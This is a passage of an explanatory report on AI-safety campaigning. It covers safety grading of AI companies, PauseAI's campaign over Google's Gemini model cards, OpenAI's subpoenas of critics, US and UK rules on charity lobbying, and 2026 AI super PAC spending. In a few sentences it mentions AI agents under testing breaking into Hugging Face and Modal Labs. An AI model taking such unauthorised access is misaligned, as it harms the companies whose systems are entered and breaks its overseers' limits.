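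The foundation did worse over its website, where visitors could fill in the blanks of an insulting letter to "Mr. Big Tobacco Executive" and email it to real employees. Some visitors added obscenities. The lower court found these emails were personal attacks, but it gave Lorillard no remedy because the breach was trivial and the foundation had already removed the feature. The Supreme Court left that decision in place. An AI campaign that helps the public write to named researchers at their work addresses could also lead to personal attacks, and some of those researchers may agree with the campaign.

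The case was about a contract, so it gives AI campaigners no special protection. They have signed no promise to avoid vilification, and ordinary defamation law applies to them. The court's attention to accuracy and tone is still a sensible guide. It is also sensible to consider how a lawsuit can harm a campaign even if the campaign wins. Lorillard sued in February 2002, and Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal* reports that the case and cuts in funding had hampered the campaign by the time it won.

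### Where the comparison with tobacco fails

Tobacco campaigners could point to more than 400,000 American deaths a year from smoking. Extinction-risk campaigners are warning about systems that nobody has built, and well-informed people disagree about the forecast. They can say that a company broke a promise as confidently as tobacco campaigners said that smoking kills, but they can't be as sure that its products will end the world.

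AI also has benefits. A country that gave it up might lose medical treatments, whereas a teenager who never smokes loses almost nothing. Listeners who find a chatbot useful at work won't believe a campaign that treats it like a cigarette. Refusing to use ChatGPT also doesn't protect anyone from superintelligence, while a teenager could protect himself from the harms of smoking by refusing cigarettes.

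How much companies differ matters most in deciding whether to name them. The tobacco companies Philip Morris and Lorillard sold much the same product and had similar things to hide, but AI companies vary a good deal in how they test their models and what they publish. Attacking AI companies as a group gives the more careful ones no credit, and so less reason to stay careful.

### Grading every company

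The Future of Life Institute tries to deal with this by grading all the companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), an independent panel reviewed nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. The scores use the US grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
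| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The overall letter grade is the least useful part of the index. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points and got the same letter as Google DeepMind, which was much further behind. The ranking also depends on what the reader cares about. Meta came fourth overall but scored lower on current harms than two Chinese companies ranked below it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the grades don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

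The indicators are more informative because a company can dispute them one at a time. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the indicator on outside testing, which records who tested a company's models, for which dangers and for how long. One entry lists nine outside testers or testing programmes and puts the longest continuous access any of them had at two to three weeks.

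Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said of the first index in 2024, "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. Publishing Ds and Fs will shame some companies anyway, but it hasn't obviously stopped them from talking to FLI. A year later, five companies answered its survey for the first time, according to FLI's press release *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Some may have been hoping for a better grade, which would suit FLI.

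The ranking could look biased because Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, was an early investor in Anthropic, the company at the top. The panel's independence is some protection against that charge, and so are its results, since a panel trying to flatter Anthropic would be unlikely to give it a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). FLI should still mention the investment wherever it announces the ranking, because its opponents will bring it up.

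### PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind

PauseAI took the opposite approach and singled out Google. In May 2024 Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises announced at a summit in Seoul. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a company describes a model and its safety tests. It published the first version of the card 22 days later. On 28 April it replaced the card's brief safety section with detailed results and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

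PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. In August it published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the governments and outside groups that test each model. *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) states openly that PauseAI ultimately wants a moratorium, but PauseAI asked Google only to keep its promises. Many of the 60 would probably not have signed a call for a moratorium.

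Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It also named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said AISI received the model only after its release.

Google behaved differently that autumn with its next major model, Gemini 3. thezvi, a blogger who reviews new models closely, noted that it came with a model card on the day of release, although the card still didn't name the outside testers. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, AISI had access to Gemini 3 Pro before the public did. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three testers for Gemini 3 as it had before, and announced a wider partnership with AISI. So Google came closer to what the parliamentarians had asked for, and being named didn't make it more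 secretive. PauseAI can claim that the changes followed its campaign but not that it caused them, because Google may have planned them anyway, and reporters and the British government were also pressing it.

### How companies and their allies answer

Companies and their allies often reply by questioning the critics' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself and burden its rivals. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, as *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates* reports. Super PACs make similar charges against campaigners and their donors.

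Accusing campaigners of fear-mongering is fair when they exaggerate, and a listener can find that out by checking the claim. People who make the accusation think that frightening the public about remote dangers leads to bad laws, and that alarmed voters don't weigh the drawbacks. But fear is a reasonable response to some facts, as the body bags showed.

Regulatory capture is a real danger, since large companies can afford costly rules more easily than start-ups can. But accusing PauseAI of it makes little sense, because PauseAI wants to stop Anthropic as well. The accusation is more plausible against Anthropic, which has given money to a political group that supports AI regulation. A critic can test it by checking who a particular rule applies to. The heaviest duties in California's 2025 law on advanced AI, usually called SB 53, fall on developers with revenues above $500 million, so the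 law does little to keep small rivals out.

The complaint about donors is partly true, since some of the movement's funders invested early in Anthropic. They might gain from rules that slowed its competitors, or the same beliefs about AI might have led them to invest and to donate. An outsider can't tell which. A campaign can make the complaint less damaging by publishing its donors' names and their holdings in AI companies before a reporter asks.

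Company leaders face the same suspicion when they warn about AI. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha writes that whenever Amodei gives such a warning, critics claim he is stoking public fear to protect his market position. Ojha disagrees and thinks Amodei feels a real duty to describe what he expects to happen. This is one reader's impression and can't settle Amodei's motives.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

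In 2025 OpenAI used the courts to investigate its critics' motives. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. It asked about their donors and requested all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Six of the groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

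Nathan Calvin works for Encode, a three-person non-profit that had criticised the restructuring and campaigned for SB 53. A sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He kept quiet until the governor had signed the bill, then published his account, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. The demand that troubled him most was for all of Encode's documents about SB 53 and its "potential impact on OpenAI". The Verge describes this demand in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

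Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was intimidating anyone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, that OpenAI wanted to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that sending a sheriff's deputy is standard procedure. He also said that OpenAI did not oppose SB 53 and only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards, but The Verge reports that OpenAI publicly fought the bill.

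OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, who was its opponent in court and had funded AI safety work before, including through a $10 million gift to FLI in 2015. The demand for everything about SB 53 is much harder to defend, because a transparency bill had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. A request limited to Musk would have covered any lobbying records that showed coordination with him.

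Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, all denied taking Musk's money. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, pointed out that his group had said Musk ran xAI so badly that he made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the group after reading about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic. SB 53 became law, and OpenAI completed its restructuring that October.

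A small group that plans to name a large company should buy insurance and find a lawyer first. Its staff should also write every email assuming the company's lawyers may read it.

### When people in the industry ask for a slower pace

In July 2026 an open letter made it harder to describe the argument over AI as the public against the industry. In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

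Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories wanted the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a pause, whereas PauseAI wants governments to stop development now. Pachocki also has more influence over the pace at OpenAI than most people who sign open letters.

OpenAI supported the letter as a company. It said in a statement that it expects AI may at some point accelerate so fast that the world will need to slow it down (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). A week earlier, it had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*,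 2026).

The prisoner's dilemma in that title is a standard problem in game theory. Each company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But each does best if it carries on while the others slow down, and worst if it slows down alone, so without an enforceable agreement they all race. This may explain why companies weakened their own promises to pause, as FLI's reviewers found that July, and then called for a collective slowdown within weeks. A less charitable explanation is that companies give up nothing by supporting a collective slowdown while nobody can bring it about.

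Amodei had been arguing for faster government action since at least June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. On 12 September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that it proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

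Campaigners can't treat these people simply as opponents, but they needn't treat them as allies. Outsiders can check Anthropic's promise about evaluators by asking who the evaluators are, what they can see and whether they may publish what they find. A campaign could welcome that promise and, in the same press release, criticise Anthropic for weakening its earlier commitment to pause. The employees who signed the letter would probably find such criticism reasonable, and they are the most likely to know when a company breaks a promise.

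### Making a fair accusation

A campaigner who wants to accuse Google in late August 2025 of breaking its promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro should start with what Google did, because she can't document a claim about its state of mind, such as "Google doesn't care about safety". Google released the model on 25 March and published the first model card 22 days later. TIME reports that the card was eight pages long, while Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports six, so she should count the pages herself or leave out the length.

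Next she needs the exact words of the promise. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* quotes two of the Seoul commitments with parts cut out, and concludes that Google violated the spirit of commitment I and explicitly violated commitment VIII. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text. In commitment I, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", but they don't promise to publish anything. Google says it did test the model before release. The suggested outside evaluators include a company's home government, which for Google is the US government, so giving the model to AISI late did not clearly break commitment I.

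In Commitment VII, companies promise public transparency, with an exception for sensitive commercial information. The campaigner's best evidence is Commitment VIII, in which companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks. Google didn't answer Fortune's direct questions about AISI in April, and gave a public answer only in August. The commitment sets no deadline, as Google could point out, but an explanation is of little use to people who have already been using the model for five months.

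An older promise applies more directly to the missing model card. At the White House in 2023, Google pledged to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google had advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals, so it would be hard for Google to argue that the pledge didn't apply. Google defended the omission by calling the release "experimental", but within days it had offered the model to all its free users.

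The campaigner should give Google a few days to respond to the accusation before she publishes it, and she should print the response. This is fair to Google and can strengthen her case. TIME learned by asking that AISI had received the model only after release, which isn't in PauseAI's own timeline.

She then has to apply the same standard to the other companies that signed. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and the Seoul commitments do cover only frontier models. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. At the end of August TIME still reported that there was no model card, so she should look for the document herself. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME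 that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. That is a good reason for choosing where to protest, but readers should still learn that xAI had done worse.

Her accusation could read like this:

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report 22 days later. In 2024 it had promised to explain "how, if at all" governments help to assess its models. It did not say until August whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it told TIME that the institute had received the model after release. Google says it tested the model before release and has kept its commitments. OpenAI also took 22 days to report on Deep Research, and xAI took about six weeks to report on Grok 4.

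She will still get some things wrong. TIME and Nolan, for example, date the Seoul commitments to February 2024, but the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives 21 May. PauseAI's protest page includes the phrase "No external evaluation", which a reader could take to mean that nobody outside Google had tested the model. After Google named its testers, "Google had published no external evaluation" would have been safer. A correction should appear at the top of the original page, with its date and the old wording, and go to everyone who received the first version, including Google.

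## Keeping public education apart from lobbying and elections

An American charity can break the law and lose its tax exemption by running an advertisement that tells viewers a senator voted against AI safety tests and asks them to vote her out, even if the advertisement is accurate. The tax code treats explaining an issue, lobbying for a bill and opposing a candidate as separate activities, and how much of each a group may do depends on how it is organised.

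Most campaign groups in the United States choose between two tax-exempt forms. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code covers charities, including educational ones. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charities can do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. Section 501(c)(4) covers "social welfare" organisations, which may lobby without limit and may campaign in elections provided this is not their primary activity (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Their donors get no deduction but can usually stay anonymous.

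Some movements set up both a charity and a 501(c)(4), and then have to keep them apart. In *Determination Letter 201408030* (2014), the US Internal Revenue Service refused charitable status to a group that shared staff, offices and a mission with a related 501(c)(4). The group had not clearly separated its activities and assets from its partner's, and much of its work was advocacy. Staff who work for both organisations should therefore record their hours for each, and the 501(c)(4) should pay its share of the rent.

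### What counts as educational

A charity's educational material can take sides, and the view it defends can be unpopular. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 86-43* (1986), the agency judges how an organisation argues and not what it believes. It wants the public to get enough of the facts to reach an independent conclusion. Four things suggest that the material is not educational:

1. Views without factual support make up a significant portion of what the organisation publishes.
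2. The organisation distorts the facts it relies on.
3. It makes substantial use of inflammatory and disparaging terms, and bases its conclusions more on strong feelings than on objective evaluation.
4. It isn't trying to help its audience understand, because it ignores what they already know about the subject.

None of these is automatically disqualifying, since the IRS considers all the circumstances and allows for exceptions. A charity can warn of human extinction if it explains why it expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable and gives its evidence. Its case would be weaker if it only repeated that everyone will die. If a charity had paid for Replacement.AI's claim that making deepfakes of your daughter is "totally legal", that would be a problem under the second point, though one bad billboard would matter less if the rest of the charity's work was sober.

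Courts have disagreed about whether these rules are clear enough. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the regulation behind them was unconstitutionally vague, in a case brought by the feminist newspaper Big Mama Rag. Three years later the same court agreed with the IRS that the National Alliance, a white supremacist group, was not educational, and noted that the four-part test made the rule less vague. In *Nationalist Movement v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue*, the US Tax Court held that the test was constitutional. Both groups that lost were white nationalist, so their cases are a poor guide to how the test would apply to an AI charity that exaggerated a statistic.

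Reed (2017), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, argues that the IRS also seems to consider whether an organisation presents opposing views, a fifth factor it has never announced. If he is right, an AI charity has a legal reason, besides honesty, to put its critics' best arguments on its website.

### How much lobbying a charity can pay for

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, and nobody can say exactly how much that is. Charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a fixed limit instead, under section 501(h), by filing a one-page form. The limit is a share of what the charity spends on its charitable purposes, and the share falls as spending rises. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives these amounts:

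| Part of the charity's spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total | | $250,000 |

The charity may spend at most a quarter of this, $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press lawmakers on specific legislation. It can spend the rest on direct lobbying, such as meeting senators' staff about a bill. Political Law Briefing (2026) confirms that the grassroots cap still applies.

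A charity can exceed its limit on grassroots lobbying while staying well within its limit on total lobbying. If its grassroots limit is $62,500 and it spends $100,000 on grassroots lobbying and nothing on direct lobbying, it owes a 25% tax on the $37,500 excess, or $9,375. A charity that lobbies too much over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption.

The overall limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. So no charity under these rules can spend more than $250,000 a year on grassroots lobbying without paying the tax. FLI's Protect What's Human campaign costs up to $8 million, 32 times that amount. A charity could run such a campaign only if nearly all the advertisements fell outside the definition of grassroots lobbying.

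The definition of lobbying is narrow enough for campaigns to keep public education apart from it. Under the current regulation, the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a message has to refer to specific legislation, reflect a view on it and encourage people to act on it. In one official example, a pamphlet about drugs includes a coupon that says "I support a drug-free America" for readers to send to their legislators. The pamphlet isn't lobbying because people don't widely associate that phrase with any particular bill. FLI's phrase "regulate AI" seems similar in this respect.

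In a local vote on a data centre, the voters count as the legislature, so asking them to vote for or against the measure is direct lobbying. The $2 million charity could spend its whole $250,000 limit that way. A treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representative has begun to negotiate it, so a charity could probably call for an international ban on superintelligence today without using any of its limit.

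Volunteers who pay their own expenses cost a charity nothing, so their time doesn't count either. But if the charity trains them to collect signatures for a bill, the cost of the training and the printed petitions does count.

### One advertisement in three versions

Suppose a US charity makes a 30-second advertisement about the break-in at Hugging Face. (Senator Hart and the AI Testing Act are invented.)

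- **Explaining a risk:** "In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Find out how companies test these systems at our website."
- **Urging a call:** "In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Call Senator Hart and ask her to vote for the AI Testing Act."
- **Opposing a candidate:** "In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Senator Hart voted against testing AI. On 3 November, vote her out."

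The charity can spend as much as it likes on the explanation, as long as its material is educational. The advertisement doesn't mention any bill or candidate.

The request to call Senator Hart is grassroots lobbying. If streaming advertisements cost 5 cents a showing, as assumed earlier, the $62,500 would buy 1.25 million showings, leaving nothing for filming. Without the request to call, the advertisement would still count if it supported the bill and said that Senator Hart was undecided, because naming an undecided or opposed legislator is a recognised way of encouraging people to act. A complaint that "most of the Senators from the Farm Belt states" hold the wrong view doesn't count, because it doesn't identify a specific senator.

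The charity could also praise the bill without naming a legislator. This usually falls outside the definition, but if the bill is highly publicised and the legislature or a full committee votes on it within two weeks after the advertisement runs, the IRS presumes that the advertisement was grassroots lobbying. The charity can rebut this by showing, for example, that it regularly runs similar advertisements whatever the legislature is doing. *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (2001), in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies the presumption to television, radio, billboards, and newspapers and magazines of general circulation. It doesn't mention the internet in that list, so a charity that plans to advertise online should ask a lawyer whether the presumption applies.

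A report can also become lobbying after it is published. Suppose the charity prints a report that supports the Act, gives it to 50 people, and two months later emails it to 10,000 with a request to write to their senators. The cost of preparing the report will probably count as lobbying, along with the cost of the email. The charity can avoid counting the report's cost by first distributing the report at least as widely without the request.

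The charity can't run the version that opposes Senator Hart, however little it spends. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes the ban as absolute and covering both direct and indirect involvement. Removing the words "vote her out" would not be enough. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007) works through 21 situations using factors such as whether a message approves or disapproves of a candidate's position, how close to an election it runs, whether the issue divides the candidates, and whether the timing follows something outside the election, such as a scheduled vote on a bill.

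The same advertisement can be lobbying or electioneering, depending on when it runs. "Call Senator Hart" is lobbying in March, when a vote is due. In late October, when no vote is due and her opponent is campaigning on AI, it looks like an attempt to defeat her.

A 501(c)(4) could run all three versions, as long as election work didn't become its primary activity. A super PAC could spend its entire budget on the third if it didn't coordinate with Senator Hart's opponent.

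### Britain and the European Union

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, sets no percentage limit on lobbying. Its guidance allows a charity to seek a change in the law to serve its charitable purpose, such as educating the public. However, the charity can't only ever do political activity, and changing the law can't be its purpose. A group that exists to get superintelligence banned therefore could not be a charity, though it could be an ordinary non-profit company.

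British charities may say they support a policy that a political party also supports, but they can't support the party or its candidates. The Charity Commission accepts emotive material if it is accurate and has a legitimate evidence base. The American test is slightly stricter, because under it heavy reliance on emotion counts against an organisation.

| | US charity, 501(c)(3) | US social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Charity in England and Wales |
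|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a risk | Yes, if educational | Yes | Yes, if it serves the charity's purpose |
| Urging a call about a bill | Yes, within the grassroots limit | Yes, without limit | Yes, but not as the charity's only continuing activity |
| Opposing a candidate | No | Yes, if elections aren't its primary activity | No |

Other British laws restrict campaigners more than charity law does. They ban political advertising on television and radio, whoever pays for it, and count advertisements that seek a change in the law as political. FLI's "Hands" ends with a demand to regulate AI, so it probably could not run on British television. During the election period, an outside group may spend only about £700 in a constituency campaigning for or against a particular parliamentary candidate. By comparison, American groups spent more than $20 million on a single congressional primary in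 2026.

The European Union's rules on political advertising have applied in full since October 2025. They cover paid messages designed to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process, so the advertisement about the AI Testing Act would count as political there even with no election near. It would need a label naming the sponsor and the law it concerned. The campaign would also need people's explicit consent, given separately for that purpose, to use their personal data to target them online.

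Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Meta, which called the requirements unworkable, also stopped taking advertisements about social issues, so it might reject even one that only explained a risk. Google's ban also covers paid political promotions by YouTube creators. A European campaign can still post videos for free, buy newspaper space or hold a march, but it can't pay either company to show strangers its case for a law.

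The bans apply to the industry's political advertisements as well as to those of campaigners. Campaigners may still suspect the two companies of silencing critics, since both build advanced AI, but there is no good evidence of that. The bans do affect the companies less, because Google can still advertise Gemini as a product and its lobbyists in Brussels can get meetings without buying advertisements.

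### The money in the 2026 elections

American law allows much more, and groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation took advantage of this in 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules, gets much of its money from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its largest known donor is Anthropic. The Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that also wants stronger rules, has rallied technology workers against the industry's political spending.

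In 2025, Meta started two political committees that concentrate on state elections, the American Technology Excellence Project and another for California. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races that year.

Reported spending totals differ considerably. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that put AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, or about $117 million together. Public First's figure is its own count, and a tracker of House and Senate seats would miss the money Leading the Future spent outside congressional races.

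Spending totals can also count the same money twice. By 14 October, Leading the Future's main committee had received $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). But $47 million of the payments went to other committees, which then bought the advertisements. Adding the transfers to the cost of the advertisements would nearly double the total. Committees don't have to file their full post-election reports until early December, so none of these figures is final.

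The largest fight came in June, in a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores had co-written New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could therefore show legislators that they might lose an election if they regulate AI, but its spending didn't elect a friendlier member of Congress.

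The group also lost support from two donors after the victory. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the group had named, said in October that he would not donate again.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Of the 17 that Public First backed, 10 won. These figures exaggerate the industry's advantage, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal records for The Intercept shortly before the election and found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI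 Super PAC* (2026).

The industry did badly when it took risks. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost, despite each having more than $500,000 of support from the network.

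*Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Guardrails Alliance planned to spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. Two of them, Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group spent more than $1 million against the two men combined. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports more than $1 million against each, which fits the announced budget less well.

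The effect of this spending is hard to judge. Democrats did very well across the country, so Flint might have lost even without the Guardrails Alliance and Graham, regardless of advertising. A swing against Republicans can't explain Gomez's loss to a democratic socialist, but one race is too little evidence to show that the advertisements worked, and Gomez may have been unpopular for reasons unrelated to AI.

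Winning candidates can also disappoint their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But opponents of regulation don't need many allies, because a federal law has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and a few senators can hold it up.

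### Why the advertisements leave out AI

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat of more than 300 online video campaigns, found that many of the advertisements never mention AI. Money from Leading the Future paid for an advertisement in Utah praising the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and for one in Texas calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's network also took opposite attitudes to Trump, depending on which party's voters it wanted to reach.

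These advertisements make sense if the aim is to help elect a candidate, because the most useful message is whatever persuades that candidate's voters. Hardly anybody chose a candidate in November mainly because of AI, judging by the pollster Brent Buchanan's figure of 1%. A Utah Democrat who dislikes Trump will respond to hearing that McAdams fought him, and may not care about a national AI framework.

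The industry has another reason to avoid the subject. Most voters think AI does more harm than good, so an advertisement saying that an AI investor wanted McAdams to win would probably have hurt him. This explanation fits Public First less well, because its view of regulation is more popular, but its advertisements still had to compete with others about prices and Trump.

The advertisements can influence politicians even if voters never learn who paid for them, because members of Congress and their staff read reports of the spending. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes the industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying away from AI safety. Bores's defeat could have that effect on a legislator in another state who never saw the advertisements.

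Money spent this way is nearly useless for an awareness campaign. Someone who sees ten advertisements about MAGA learns nothing about AI, even if a group worried about extinction paid for them all. The candidate may later vote for a good law, but he can't claim that his voters asked for it, and he may find the law harder to defend when the industry attacks.

### Company money and independence

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the Public First network. If the network spent all $40 million on the midterms, Anthropic paid for nearly two-thirds of the $63 million.

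There is a reasonable case for Public First taking Anthropic's money. Without it, the group might have had about $23 million against Leading the Future's $54 million, and legislators would have heard mainly from the industry's side. Anthropic would also have to obey the rules Public First wants. No report on the gifts shows that the company told the group what to say.

Public First can't plausibly call itself independent of the AI industry. Its staff know they could lose their largest donor if they campaigned for a pause or against Anthropic by name, so they may avoid such campaigns without anyone asking them to. Outsiders can look for evidence of independence by checking whether the group has ever supported a rule that Anthropic opposed.

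Anthropic's $40 million also makes the charge of serving the company easier to believe when it is made against groups that never took the money, even PauseAI. A small group that publishes its donors' names should also state whether it accepts money from AI companies, preferably before it appears at a press conference beside Public First.

Election funding is only partly public on both sides. Official records show that $15.4 million of the money given to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, came from Public First Action. They don't show who funded Public First Action, because a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic announced its gifts, but other donors are much harder to identify. Campaigners who complain about Build American AI's secret donors should expect opponents to point this out.

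Leading the Future's super PACs have to name their donors, but their spending can be hard to trace. Sledge reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

The Democratic Party tried another remedy in November. Candidates in its official debates for the 2028 presidential nomination will have to promise to denounce certain advertisements that super PACs and 501(c)(4)s buy to influence the primary. The party can't stop the groups from running these advertisements. The promise also doesn't cover advertisements purely about policy, so an AI company could still pay for a month of policy advertisements about China before the first debate.

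Even full disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and it can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The experiment wasn't about politics, but an AI group could make the same mistake if it treats disclosing its funding as permission to be less careful.

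Besides labelling company money, a group that takes it can cap any one donor's share of its budget, publish the terms of each gift, and have people with no ties to the donor decide which companies to criticise. With a 10% cap, losing a donor would hurt the group but not close it, so its staff could criticise the company without risking all their jobs. Under that cap, Public First would have had to turn down most of Anthropic's $40 million.

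## Measuring whether a campaign worked

Donors want to know whether their money changed anything, but the campaign staff who report to them usually hope for another grant, so they are tempted to use weak evidence. View counts are free to collect and always look like progress, while a proper trial is expensive and may show that the campaign did very little.

### Views and searches

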